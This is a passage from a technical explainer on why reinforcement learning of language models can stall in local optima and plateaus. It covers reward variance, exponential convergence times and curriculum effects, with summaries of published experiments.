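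V has a local minimum at a ≈ 0.47. If a policy starts to the right of it, at a = 1, training increases a and V rises towards 1. If a policy starts to the left, at a = 0.2, training decreases a and V rises only towards 0.6. With exact gradients and small steps, the second policy never crosses the minimum, because every path to the best output begins with a drop in V.

The linearity argument is still correct, but the policy can't make the change that the argument relies on. At a = 0.2, the policy would do better if it moved some probability directly to the best output. But the only way to make that output more likely is to raise a, which also raises the probability of the worthless middle output relative to the first. Raising a from 0.2 to 0.25 moves 4.5 percentage points of probability away from the first output, with 2.9 going to the middle one and 1.5 to the best, so V falls from 0.516 to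 0.505. If each output had its own logit, a policy starting from the same probabilities would eventually reach the best output.

The trap at 0.6 has no local optimum at any finite θ, because V keeps rising slowly as a shrinks. A KL penalty can create one. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the penalised objective has a local optimum at a ≈ 0.0027, where the policy produces the first output 99.7% of the time, and a better optimum on the other side of the valley. So the guarantee that a KL penalty leaves only one optimum also depends on having free logits.

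The order of the rewards causes the trap. In this example, the slope of V with respect to θ equals the covariance between feature and reward over the policy's outputs. At a = 0.2 the policy mostly produces the first two outputs, and the one with the lower feature has the higher reward, so the covariance is negative and training lowers θ. If the rewards were 0, 0.6 and 1, reward would increase with the feature, and training would raise V towards 1 from any start.

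Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a general condition in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*. They give four outputs rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6 and describe each with two features. In one arrangement of the features, a policy that starts by producing mostly the worst output climbs through plateaus at 7 and 8 and reaches 9, though the run they plot takes 8.5 million updates. When they swap the features of the second and third outputs, training from the same starting parameters ends at 8. That plateau now lies between lower ones at 6 and 7, so there is no uphill path to 9.

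A linear function of the features fits the rewards about equally badly in both arrangements, so the quality of the fit doesn't predict whether training gets stuck. Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that training reaches the best output if some linear function of the features ranks the outputs in the same order as their rewards and the features meet a second condition, called non-domination. The proof covers a single choice among finitely many outputs, with fixed features and exact gradients. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) also uses the ordering condition, and shows that training on sampled outputs then converges with probability 1. Without conditions like these, a policy with shared features can have exponentially many local optima.

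A language model has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so it can't have a free logit for each response, and the guarantee against local optima doesn't apply. The examples with traps don't transfer directly either, because their features are fixed, while training a language model usually changes its features. Shang and colleagues describe the optimisation of even linear softmax policies as not well understood. Local optima are therefore possible in a language model, but these results don't show how often they stop a real training run.

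### Tasks with many steps

In many tasks, the policy makes a series of choices. At each step, it is in some *state* and picks an *action*, which leads to the next state and may earn a reward. When a language model writes a response, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text. Theorists usually discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, for some γ below 1.

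Expected reward is linear in the probabilities of complete sequences, but not jointly linear in the probabilities of the individual choices, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a task gives a reward of 1 only when the policy makes two correct choices, with probabilities p and q, then the expected reward is V = pq. When both probabilities are zero, raising only one of them leaves V at zero.

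The *policy improvement theorem* still provides some reassurance. *Agent Spaces* (Raisbeck, Allen and Lee, 2021) states it for tasks with finitely many states and actions, bounded and discounted rewards, and the *Markov property*, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. In such a task, every policy that isn't optimal has a better neighbour that differs from it in exactly one state. The neighbour does at least as well from every state and strictly better from at least one.

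However, the current policy may never reach the state from which the neighbour does better. In the two-choice task, suppose the policy makes the wrong choice both times. Correcting the second choice raises the reward from the state after a correct first choice, but the policy never reaches that state, so its reward from the beginning stays at zero. Correcting the first choice raises that reward only if the second has already been corrected. The theorem guarantees an improvement when the objective includes the reward from every state, but a learner trained only on the reward from the beginning can still face a plateau.

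The theorem also assumes that a policy can change its response in one state without changing its response in any other. Most current policies don't store a separate response for each state. Raisbeck and colleagues note that many current problems are infinite, not Markov, or too large for the classic algorithm based on the theorem.

Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, show how slow improvement can be when a policy can't treat each state separately. Their policies make T choices between 0 and 1 and observe only how many choices they have already made, so each policy is a string of T bits. The learner knows the exact cost of every policy that differs from its current one in a single bit, and always moves to the one with the lowest cost. Chang and colleagues prove that for some costs, this learner needs on the order of 2^T updates to reach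 even a local optimum.

These costs are built from a long path through the strings that never comes next to an earlier part of itself. For T = 3, one such path is 000, 001, 011, 111, 110. The cost falls at every step of the path, and every string off the path has the highest cost, so the learner can't take a shortcut. The longest such path visits at least a fixed fraction of all the strings, and for T = 20 there are about a million strings. The learner makes progress at every update, so this is slow convergence.

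This result is a worst case for a particular type of learner. The construction doesn't work if the cost counts wrong choices, because each correction then lowers the cost on its own. The theorem also concerns moves between neighbouring policies, much like the searches in the previous section, and doesn't directly apply to softmax policy gradients.

### Reaching the optimum, eventually

Agarwal and colleagues proved that when a softmax policy is trained from any finite starting logits, its expected reward from every state approaches the best possible value as the number of updates goes to infinity. They assume finitely many states and actions, a separate logit for every action in every state, exact gradients, a step size of at most (1 − γ)³/8, and a nonzero chance of starting in each state during training. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and they conjectured that convergence could be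 exponentially slow.

The condition on starting states avoids the problem in the two-choice task because some runs start after the first correct choice. For a language model, the equivalent would be to start some training runs from every possible partial response. Mei, Xiao and colleagues show that training can fail without this condition in a task made of separate one-choice problems. If training never starts in one of the problems, the policy learns nothing about it and can settle permanently on a bad choice there. They leave open whether the condition is also necessary when a task's states are connected.

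Mei, Xiao and colleagues bound the shortfall by a constant divided by the number of updates, under the same assumptions as Agarwal and colleagues' theorem. The constant grows with 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that the best action has in any state at any time during training. If the policy makes a single choice among K outputs and starts uniform, c is at least 1/K, and the shortfall after t updates is at most 5K²/t. From a less favourable start, a policy can spend thousands of updates near a mediocre output, even with only three outputs. In a task with many steps, c can become extremely small even from a uniform start.

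Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a task in which this happens. It has at most three actions per state, and training uses exact gradients, begins with a uniform policy and is equally likely to start in any state. The theorem applies when γ is above 0.96, the step size is below (1 − γ)²/5, and the number of states S is at least a constant times (1 − γ)^−6. To bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, with rewards between −1 and 1, training with step size η needs at least

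(c₁/η) · S^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ))) updates

where c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants. The exponent on S itself grows exponentially as γ approaches 1, that is, as the policy has to plan further ahead.

The task contains a chain of key states. Learning each one takes at least roughly T^1.5 updates, where T is the number needed for the state two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the state two places later takes at least about 32,000, and the next two at the same spacing take at least about 5.6 million and 13 billion. In a task with many steps, an action that leads to high reward only after the right later choices can look worse than the alternatives until the policy has learned those choices. Meanwhile, training makes that action less likely, so its probability takes even longer to recover.

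This result is compatible with the two convergence theorems, because the policy in Li and colleagues' task eventually reaches the optimum. But the task is artificial and very large. With γ = 0.97, (1 − γ)^−6 is already about 1.4 billion. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of fast convergence for this method, but it doesn't show that ordinary tasks are this slow.

*Natural policy gradient* avoids the exponential wait by rescaling the gradient. With free logits, each logit then changes in proportion to its advantage, without the factor π(y), so the update for a good action isn't smaller because the action is rare. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, a uniform starting policy and a large enough step size, this method gets within ε of the best value in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, however many states and actions there are. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and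 1, the value can be at most 100, and 20,000 updates are enough to get within 1 of the best. Li and colleagues think this helps explain why PPO, which is related to natural policy gradient, works better in practice than plain policy gradient. However, the bound assumes that the exact advantage of every action is available, including actions that the policy almost never samples.

Natural policy gradient can also fail when outputs share parameters. It reaches 9 in the four-output arrangement where the plain method stops at 8. But when Mei, Dai and colleagues swap the features of the first and second outputs in the original arrangement, natural policy gradient stops at 8 and the plain method reaches 9.

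## Plateaus caused by rewards that barely separate outputs

Under the logit rule, training changes an output's logit only slightly if the policy rarely produces that output, which caused most of the slow training in the previous section. The change is also small when the output's reward is close to the current average. This can be true of every likely output at once, and training is then slow even if the reward ranks all the outputs correctly.

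### The same ranking with different gaps

The *reward variance* for a prompt is the average squared distance between an output's reward and the policy's expected reward V:

Var = the sum of π(y) · (r(y) − V)² over all outputs y

The variance of the reward under a policy equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independent samples from that policy, so it measures how well the reward separates the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. The usual test of a reward model is its *accuracy*, the share of output pairs that it ranks in the same order as the ground truth reward. Accuracy doesn't depend on how much the rewards in each pair differ.

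The two rewards below rank four outputs identically, and both run from 0 to 1.

| Output | Probability | Spread-out reward | Squeezed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| C | 19.9% | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |

The spread-out reward has a variance of about 0.098, and the squeezed one about 0.001. By the logit rule, the push on output C is 0.103 under the spread-out reward and 0.0024 under the squeezed one, about 43 times weaker. The squeezed reward clearly separates D from the other outputs, but the policy produces D only once in a thousand samples.

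If each output has its own logit, the squared length of the gradient is the sum of π(y)² · (r(y) − V)² over all outputs y. Because π(y)² is never larger than π(y), this sum is at most the reward variance, Var. The length of the gradient is therefore at most the reward standard deviation.

### Why the gradient vanishes

The idea goes back to Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, who proved a similar bound for models that write text piece by piece using shared parameters. For rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient of the expected reward on a prompt satisfies

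length of the gradient ≤ 6 · L · J · s^(2/3)

where s is the reward standard deviation for that prompt, L is the length of the output in tokens (pieces of text), and J is the most that a small change in the parameters can move the logits at any point in the output.

The proof picks a distance c and treats outputs whose reward is within c of V separately from the rest. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the gradient, because the probabilities add up to 1, so only distances from V matter. The outputs within c of V therefore contribute at most 2LJc. Each output farther away could contribute a lot, but Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to s²/c², which limits their total contribution to 4LJs²/c². Lowering c shrinks the first limit and raises the second. With c = s^(2/3), the limits are 2LJs^(2/3) and 4LJs^(2/3), which add up to the bound.

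Making s 1,000 times smaller makes the bound 100 times smaller. L and J can be large, so the bound is a poor estimate of the gradient's length, but the gradient must still go to zero as s does. The bound doesn't include the expected reward, so it limits the gradient as much when all of a policy's likely outputs score about −0.9 as when they all score about 0.9.

Neither PPO nor the Adam optimiser solves the problem. PPO's gradient is subject to the same bound at the start of each iteration, and can exceed it later only to the extent that the policy has changed since then. Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch of prompts, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

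### Evidence from the 2023 experiments

Razin, Zhou and colleagues trained two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on the seven text-generation datasets of the GRUE benchmark. They compared reinforcement learning with *supervised finetuning*, which trains the model on example answers. In three of the datasets, the original model's outputs for many prompts received low, nearly identical rewards. One of these was NarrativeQA, which consists of questions about passages of text. The original model often continued the passage instead of answering, and its continuations all scored about equally badly.

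Reinforcement learning changed the reward on such prompts much less than on others. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and how much its average reward changed was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised finetuning. On a dataset of film reviews, which had few such prompts, the correlation was 0.72 under both. Reinforcement learning also fell further behind supervised finetuning on datasets with more of these prompts.

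These results may also have arisen because the policy failed to sample good answers, which made the estimated gradients poor. To rule this out, the researchers used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained a network to spread its probability over several randomly chosen labels for each example. Then they gave one label a reward of 1 and the others −1. For some examples, the rewarded label was not among those the network had learned to produce, so nearly all its outputs scored −1. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning couldn't reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, though it did on the rest. Supervised finetuning quickly learned both groups of examples. The same thing happened with three kinds of network, on two image datasets and one text dataset.

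For a simple linear model, they also proved that reinforcement learning takes time on the order of at least 1/s² to make the correct label the most likely one, while supervised finetuning takes at most on the order of ln(1/s). Ignoring constants, these bounds are 10,000 and 4.6 when s is 0.01, and a million and 6.9 when s is 0.001.

On NarrativeQA, the usual adjustments to reinforcement learning didn't help. Default settings reached an average training reward of 0.101, and the best of nine variants with higher learning rates, more random sampling or an entropy bonus reached 0.080. Supervised finetuning followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.537. With 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual supervised steps, this approach still reached 96% of the reward obtained with the full supervised phase. Supervised finetuning changes which outputs are likely, so the same reward function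 now separates them. The models in these experiments were small, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

### From a small gradient to a slow rise

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in 2025 that it can't. When the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the parameters can't soon reach a steeper region. With exact gradients and very small steps, the time needed to gain a fixed amount of expected reward is at least

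constant · (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts. The constant depends on the size of the gain, the strength of the KL penalty, the output length and the quantity J from the earlier bound. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The gain can be in any reward, including the ground-truth reward, and on any prompt.

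The actual time can be much longer than the minimum. When each output has its own logit, the minimum grows as the variance to the power −1/2. In the two-output example from the first section, if the better output starts at a probability of 1%, the bound gives a minimum of 4.4 units of time to reach 50%, but the actual time is about 54. Starting from 0.1%, the minimum is 14 and the actual time is about 506. In principle, J could grow enough during training to make up for a low variance, but the experiments below gave no sign of that.

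Accuracy puts no lower bound on reward variance, so a reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove this by taking a reward that ranks outputs correctly and compressing its values into a range of width 1/T. The policy then needs time at least proportional to T to gain a fixed amount of ground truth reward, and T can be arbitrarily large. They compare this with a reward model that gives 1 to a single good output and almost 0 to all the others, which it ranks in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible outputs, the second model's accuracy is at most 0.2%, yet the policy makes the same gain in time on the order of 1/p, where p is the initial probability of the good output.

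This comparison is deliberately extreme. The slow reward is slow partly because all its values are tiny, although the squeezed reward in the table uses the full range and still has a low variance. The fast reward succeeds because the one output it singles out is good. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any pair of accuracy levels, and at each level some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly. The result is therefore a reason not to judge reward models by accuracy alone, but it gives no reason to prefer inaccurate ones.

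### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward. Suppose two outputs, P and Q, are both good. One reward model gives P a reward of 1 and everything else −1, and a second does the same for Q. A policy that produces P 30% of the time and Q 0.01% of the time has a reward variance of 0.84 under the first model and 0.0004 under the second, so it will learn quickly from the first and hardly at all from the second. A policy with the two probabilities swapped will learn faster from the second model. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove this for families of starting policies that all have the same initial ground truth reward, so the difference isn't due to one policy starting out better.

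They also tested four public reward models on several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that produced the largest gain in ground truth reward varied from policy to policy, so a single ranking of reward models, like those that benchmarks publish, can't identify the best one for every policy. RM-Gemma-2B scored lowest of the four on the benchmark RewardBench, but it had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gain in proxy reward. It was too inaccurate to also produce the largest gain in ground truth reward.

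### Seven rewards for one policy

In their main experiment, Razin, Wang and colleagues trained the same policy with different rewards. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, after supervised finetuning on example answers. Asking people to judge every output would have been expensive, so the researchers used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth.

Five of the seven rewards were models trained on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. They differed in how many of their training prompts had *on-policy* outputs, meaning outputs sampled from the starting policy, and how many had outputs from an existing dataset. The sixth was ArmoRM with its rewards multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts. This preserved the ranking within every prompt, so the reward remained perfectly accurate overall but was nearly flat on that half. The seventh was ArmoRM unchanged.

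Multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c², so the researchers first put all seven rewards on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation over 5,000 outputs, ten for each of 500 prompts.

| Reward | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on the existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
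| Learned, 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth, flattened on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

On this scale, the total variance over all 5,000 outputs is 1, so the ground truth's value of 0.256 means that only about a quarter of its variance is between answers to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts and can't help the policy learn which answer to prefer. Every learned reward model separated the policy's own answers more widely than the ground truth did.

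The researchers trained the policy with RLOO for six epochs, three times with each reward. The flattened reward raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than the less accurate learned models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the ground truth reward more than training on the ground truth directly. With longer training on a learned model, the ground truth reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. With accurate rewards, the policy also reached a given ground truth reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

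The next table gives the correlation between properties of the rewards and the gains after one epoch, for this experiment and a repeat with the smaller Pythia-1B.

| Property | Proxy gain, 2.8B | Ground truth gain, 2.8B | Proxy gain, 1B | Ground truth gain, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.76 | −0.28 | −0.52 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy on the existing dataset | −0.93 | −0.51 | −0.78 | −0.07 |
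| Variance and accuracy averaged | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Variance predicted the gain in proxy reward very well in both experiments. It predicted the gain in ground truth reward well for the larger model but only weakly for the smaller one, and combining variance with accuracy predicted this gain better than variance alone in both. The correlations come from only a handful of rewards. One of these was designed to be accurate and flat, which helps make the correlations for accuracy negative. Razin, Wang and colleagues point out that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with the gain.

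The experiment gives stronger support for the theorem's direction, that lower variance means slower training, than for its exponent. The theorem alone predicts only a modest difference between these rewards, since lowering the variance from 0.630 to 0.111 raises the minimum time by a factor of less than 1.8. The experiment also judged the policy only by ArmoRM's scores, and people might have judged its answers differently. The researchers got similar findings when they used a different reward model as the ground truth.

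### Dividing by the standard deviation

Multiplying all rewards by a constant larger than 1 spreads them apart and raises their variance, but it may not help because it amplifies the noise in the sampled gradient along with the signal. Razin, Wang and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as without the scaling.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is more selective because it uses a separate standard deviation for each prompt's group of samples. With the squeezed reward, a group of eight samples has a 99.2% chance of not containing D. In those groups, GRPO would make the same update with either reward, because the squeezed rewards for A, B and C are exactly one fortieth of the spread-out ones and the division cancels that factor. It would also cancel the factor of 0.001 in the flattened reward from the Pythia experiment, which used RLOO and one scale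 for all prompts. Razin, Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions extend to GRPO, but their GRPO runs repeated the comparison of public reward models, not the test of the flattened reward.

Division helps less when the low variance comes from the better output being rare. In the two-output example, with exact gradients, dividing by the true standard deviation lets the better output's probability rise from 1% to 50% in about 10 units of time instead of 54. Starting from 0.1%, it takes about 32 units instead of 506. The wait still grows as the better output gets rarer, but much more slowly. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the same effect as a change of objective. For rewards that are simply right or wrong, and with large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 · arcsin(√p) over prompts instead of the average success rate p. A small improvement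 on a prompt then counts in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is about five times as much at a success rate of 1% as at 50%. Prompts that the policy already solves 99% of the time get the same extra weight. Division still doesn't help when every sample in a group fails.

Errors in the reward are a more serious problem. Suppose the real differences between the likely answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the reward model adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Only about 4% of the variance in the rewards then reflects real differences. Division gives this prompt, which would otherwise have little influence on training, as much influence as any other, and the policy mostly learns the reward model's mistakes from it.

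*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation speeds up convergence. In experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models, this method did better than no normalisation and better than using one scale for all prompts. The advantage appeared midway through training, when the variances of different prompts had become more different. But in 7-billion-parameter models, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable.

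Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, take the opposite approach and drop prompts with low reward variance. They trained language models on multi-turn tasks and sorted the prompts into six groups by reward variance. The gradient from the task reward grew with the variance, but the gradient from the KL penalty and entropy bonus was the same size in all six groups, so these two terms dominated the update on the lowest-variance prompts. Wang and colleagues argue that such updates push the policy towards stock reasoning that varies from sample to sample but hardly depends on the prompt. If they are right, a policy on a plateau can get worse while its reward curve is flat. Keeping only the highest-variance prompts at each step improved performance on planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding tasks.

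Normalisation strengthens the training signal from the prompts that this filter removes. Which is better should depend on whether small differences in reward reflect real differences in quality. They may be worth enlarging when they come from a unit test that reliably gives partial credit, but those from a learned reward model could easily be errors.

### How this plateau differs from one in search

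A plateau in program search is a set of programs connected by single edits, whereas a plateau in training is a region of the policy's parameter space where the expected reward is flat. A small change in the parameters shifts probability between outputs the policy already produces, so two programs that share no instructions can both affect the local slope of the expected reward if the policy writes both often. A correct program that the policy hardly ever writes adds almost nothing to the slope, even if it is one edit away from a common one.

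A search that accepts an edit exactly when it doesn't raise the cost uses only the ranking of programs, so it would make the same decisions with the squeezed reward as with the spread-out one. The same is true of best-of-n sampling. Small gaps in a perfectly accurate reward can therefore create a plateau for policy gradients but not for these two methods. Koenig and colleagues' search does respond to the size of the gaps, because it sometimes accepts a worse program. Dividing all its costs by 1,000 has the same effect as multiplying β by 1,000, so the search would wander at random, whereas a policy trained on a reward with gaps that small would barely move.

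A search leaves a plateau through one lucky edit, whereas a policy on a very slight slope speeds up, because the reward variance rises as the better output becomes more common. Restarting from the same policy with the same reward helps little, because it brings back the same low variance. A different reward model, or a short phase of supervised finetuning, changes the slope.

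## Plateaus on tasks the policy almost never solves

Reward variance is also close to zero when the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct and the policy almost never solves the task, because nearly every answer scores zero. Rescaling can enlarge small differences between rewards, but it has no effect when all the rewards are zero. The policy has to produce a correct answer by chance before training can make correct answers more common.

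### Groups in which every answer fails

If GRPO or RLOO samples eight answers to a prompt and all of them fail, every advantage is 0 and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. If each answer succeeds with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)^8.

| Success rate | Groups of eight that fail completely | Groups needed, on average, to get one with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 1.8 |
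| 1% | 92% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 125 |
| 0.01% | 99.92% | 1,250 |

The rare group with a success produces a large update. If one answer in eight is correct, RLOO gives it an advantage of 1 and each failure −1/7. GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about 2.6 and −0.38. Averaged over many groups, RLOO's update matches the exact gradient, which is tiny but not zero. But a real run has long stretches with no update and an occasional large one, so its progress depends on how many samples the developers can draw. Larger groups are less likely to contain only failures, but they don't raise the number of correct answers per thousand samples.

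### Methods that still need an occasional success

Prakash and Buvanesh tested whether more elaborate algorithms can overcome such plateaus. Their task uses a star-shaped graph, with several paths running outwards from a centre node. The prompt lists the connections, and the policy has to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. It can follow one path to its end and, if the endpoint is wrong, go back and try another. In the hard version, with ten paths of ten nodes each, the starting policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never succeeded.

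A plain version of GRPO earned no reward on this task, as expected. Three methods designed for rare rewards also earned none.

- *VinePPO* tries to give credit to the steps that matter. It has the policy finish a partial answer several times from before and after each step, and scores the step by the change in the success rate.
- *Progress Rewards* does the same, but a different policy, called the prover, finishes the answers. It adds these step scores to the reward for the final answer.
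- *Best-of-N-aware finetuning* trains the policy to get at least one answer right in N attempts, which should encourage it to vary its answers.

VinePPO failed because it subtracts one success rate from another, and both were zero. Progress Rewards had the same problem with a prover that never succeeded. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard problems. These produced nonzero step scores about 50% and 60% of the time, but the policy still learned nothing useful, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect the provers were too unlike the policy. The policy may not benefit from a partial answer that only a more capable prover can finish.

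Best-of-N-aware finetuning gives very large weights to failures when failure is nearly certain. In tests on a smaller graph, the method pushed the policy away from its own answers so hard that the answers collapsed into repetition. A stronger KL penalty prevented the collapse, but the policy still didn't learn.

All four methods learned an easy version of the task, with three paths of three nodes, which the starting policy already solved about 20% of the time. Broken code is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on the hard version, although Prakash and Buvanesh had to write some of the implementations themselves and tested only one small model.

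### Easier tasks in the training mix

The remedy that worked was to change the training data and keep the algorithm the same. When Prakash and Buvanesh made half the training problems smaller graphs, with five paths of five nodes, plain GRPO learned the hard task as well. The prover that solved about 65% of the hard problems had trained only on these smaller graphs. Most of the improvement on hard problems can therefore come before any of them has earned a reward. This is possible because the policy uses shared parameters across problems. If each answer to each prompt had its own logit, training on small graphs would not improve performance on large ones.

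Mixing in other easy graphs didn't help. When the mix included graphs with two paths of five nodes, the policy often explored only two branches before answering, even on graphs with ten. When it included graphs with five paths of two nodes, the policy learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and showed no sign of backtracking on harder graphs. In both cases the average reward levelled off near 0.5, because the policy solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half. A developer who saw only the average could think the policy was moderately good at both kinds of problem.

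Training on an equal mix of the hard kind of problem and all three easier kinds also worked, and the training reward reached 1.0. Developers therefore may not need to know in advance which easier problems will help, as long as some of the ones they include do. Prakash and Buvanesh leave open how far this extends to mathematics or ordinary programming.

### A long wait, then sudden success

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) got a policy off a similar plateau by temporarily changing the reward. They adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, into a small new programming language. The policy had to write programs in it that accept tapes containing a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems, even with 128 attempts at each.

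Training with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise made no progress, so Sun and colleagues added a warm-up phase that rewarded the share of tests passed. This reward soon levelled off with hardly any complete solutions. After they switched to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, rose abruptly, and ended near 100%. At the speed they report, 1,000 steps take about three days on 16 H100 processors, so the plateau would have lasted more than a day.

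Sun and colleagues call the jump *grokking* and interpret it as the moment when the policy discovers the key strategy. The term usually describes a model that memorises its training data and only much later starts to generalise, but here the jump is in the success rate on the training problems themselves.

The curve can jump without such a moment, though. In the two-output example from the first section, the better output's probability takes a long time to rise from 0.1% to 50%, and it is below 1% for about nine-tenths of that time, so smooth growth looks like a long plateau followed by a jump. The success rate alone can't show whether the policy found a new strategy or a rare one gradually became common.

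The same pattern appeared with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, on the same task. It also appeared when Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with the success rate jumping to about 70% near step 200. On another Manufactoria task, which involves matching more general patterns, Sun and colleagues kept training after the success rate had converged, and it later collapsed. Their default settings had no KL penalty, which may have contributed to the collapse. They recommend stabilising such runs or stopping them early.

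Saving correct answers and adding up to three of them to later groups made the jump happen earlier, but the policy then took longer to converge, probably because the saved answers came from older versions of it. Showing the policy the tests it failed and letting it continue its answer also made the jump happen earlier, but made training less stable.

The warm-up doesn't always work. On a harder Manufactoria task called PREPEND, the share of tests passed rose a little then levelled off, and the policy never produced a complete solution.

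### Why gaps in difficulty cause plateaus

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) proved how the spacing between easy and hard problems affects these plateaus, using a simplified setting, in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. Each problem gives a starting state and a list of L operations to apply in order. The reward is 1 if the final state is right and 0 otherwise. The policy is a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the network behind most language models. It can already apply any single operation, so it only has to learn which operation in the list comes next.

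Let Δ be the probability that the policy gives the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated wrong one, and let d be the number of possible states. Once the policy has begun to focus on the right operations, approximately,

success rate = 1/d + (1 − 1/d) · Δ^L

training signal ∝ Δ^L · (1 − Δ)

The term 1/d is the chance of guessing the final state. Leaving guesses aside, a policy with Δ = 0.9 solves about 59% of problems with 5 operations but fewer than 1% of those with 45. At Δ = 0.99, it solves about 95% of the short problems and 64% of the long ones. In the full model, a longer list also lowers Δ, which makes long problems even harder. The factor Δ^L keeps the signal from long problems negligible until the policy is very reliable at each step. The factor 1 − Δ makes the signal from short problems fade as the policy masters them.

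Suppose the training mix contains problems of several lengths, each R times the one before. If R is small, the longer problems start to provide a signal while the shorter ones still do, and progress continues with little interruption. If R is large, the policy almost perfects the shorter problems before the longer ones provide any signal. In between, it improves only through the faint signal that remains from the shorter problems, and the reward is nearly flat at every length.

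Huang and colleagues measure the plateau from the time the policy reaches 99% success at one length to the time it reaches 1% at the next. If R grows without limit as d grows, the plateau lasts on the order of

(M/η) · d^(C − 1) updates

where M is the greatest length, η is the step size, and C is a constant that describes how sharply the policy recognises a single operation. If R is a fixed number of at least 2, the exponent of d falls by at least C²/(C + R). With C = 6, for example, large gaps give a plateau proportional to d^5, while R = 12 gives at most d^3 and R = 3 at most d^1. These expressions leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The rise from 1% to 99% is much faster than the longest plateaus, which is why the success rate seems to jump.

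The theorem assumes exact gradients, a number of states that tends to infinity, and a policy that initially pays equal attention to every operation in the list. It also assumes that applying the operations in the wrong order almost never leads to the right final state, and that problems differ in difficulty only because of their length.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained language models on multiplication, using groups of eight answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it trained only on pairs of three-digit or four-digit numbers, but its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when it trained only on five-digit numbers. When the training mix included every length from three to nine digits, the policy learned the lengths in order, from easiest to hardest. When the mix included only three, six and nine digits, accuracy on nine-digit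 numbers stayed at zero throughout.

But similar difficulty isn't enough if the problems require different methods. Sun and colleagues compared two intermediate tasks that were about equally hard for existing models. Practice at matching colour patterns helped the policy learn to find colour sequences, while practice at reading colours as binary digits and comparing numbers didn't. Likewise, the small graphs that didn't help in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments taught the policy methods that don't work on larger ones.

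### When one skill holds back another

Easier tasks can even delay harder ones. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, gave an earlier account of plateaus between skills that a policy learns one after another. In their simplest example, there are two situations and two actions, and the right action differs between the situations. The policy has separate parameters for each situation, plus a shared one that makes the same action more likely in both. If p and q are the probabilities of choosing correctly in the two situations, then with exact gradients and very small steps

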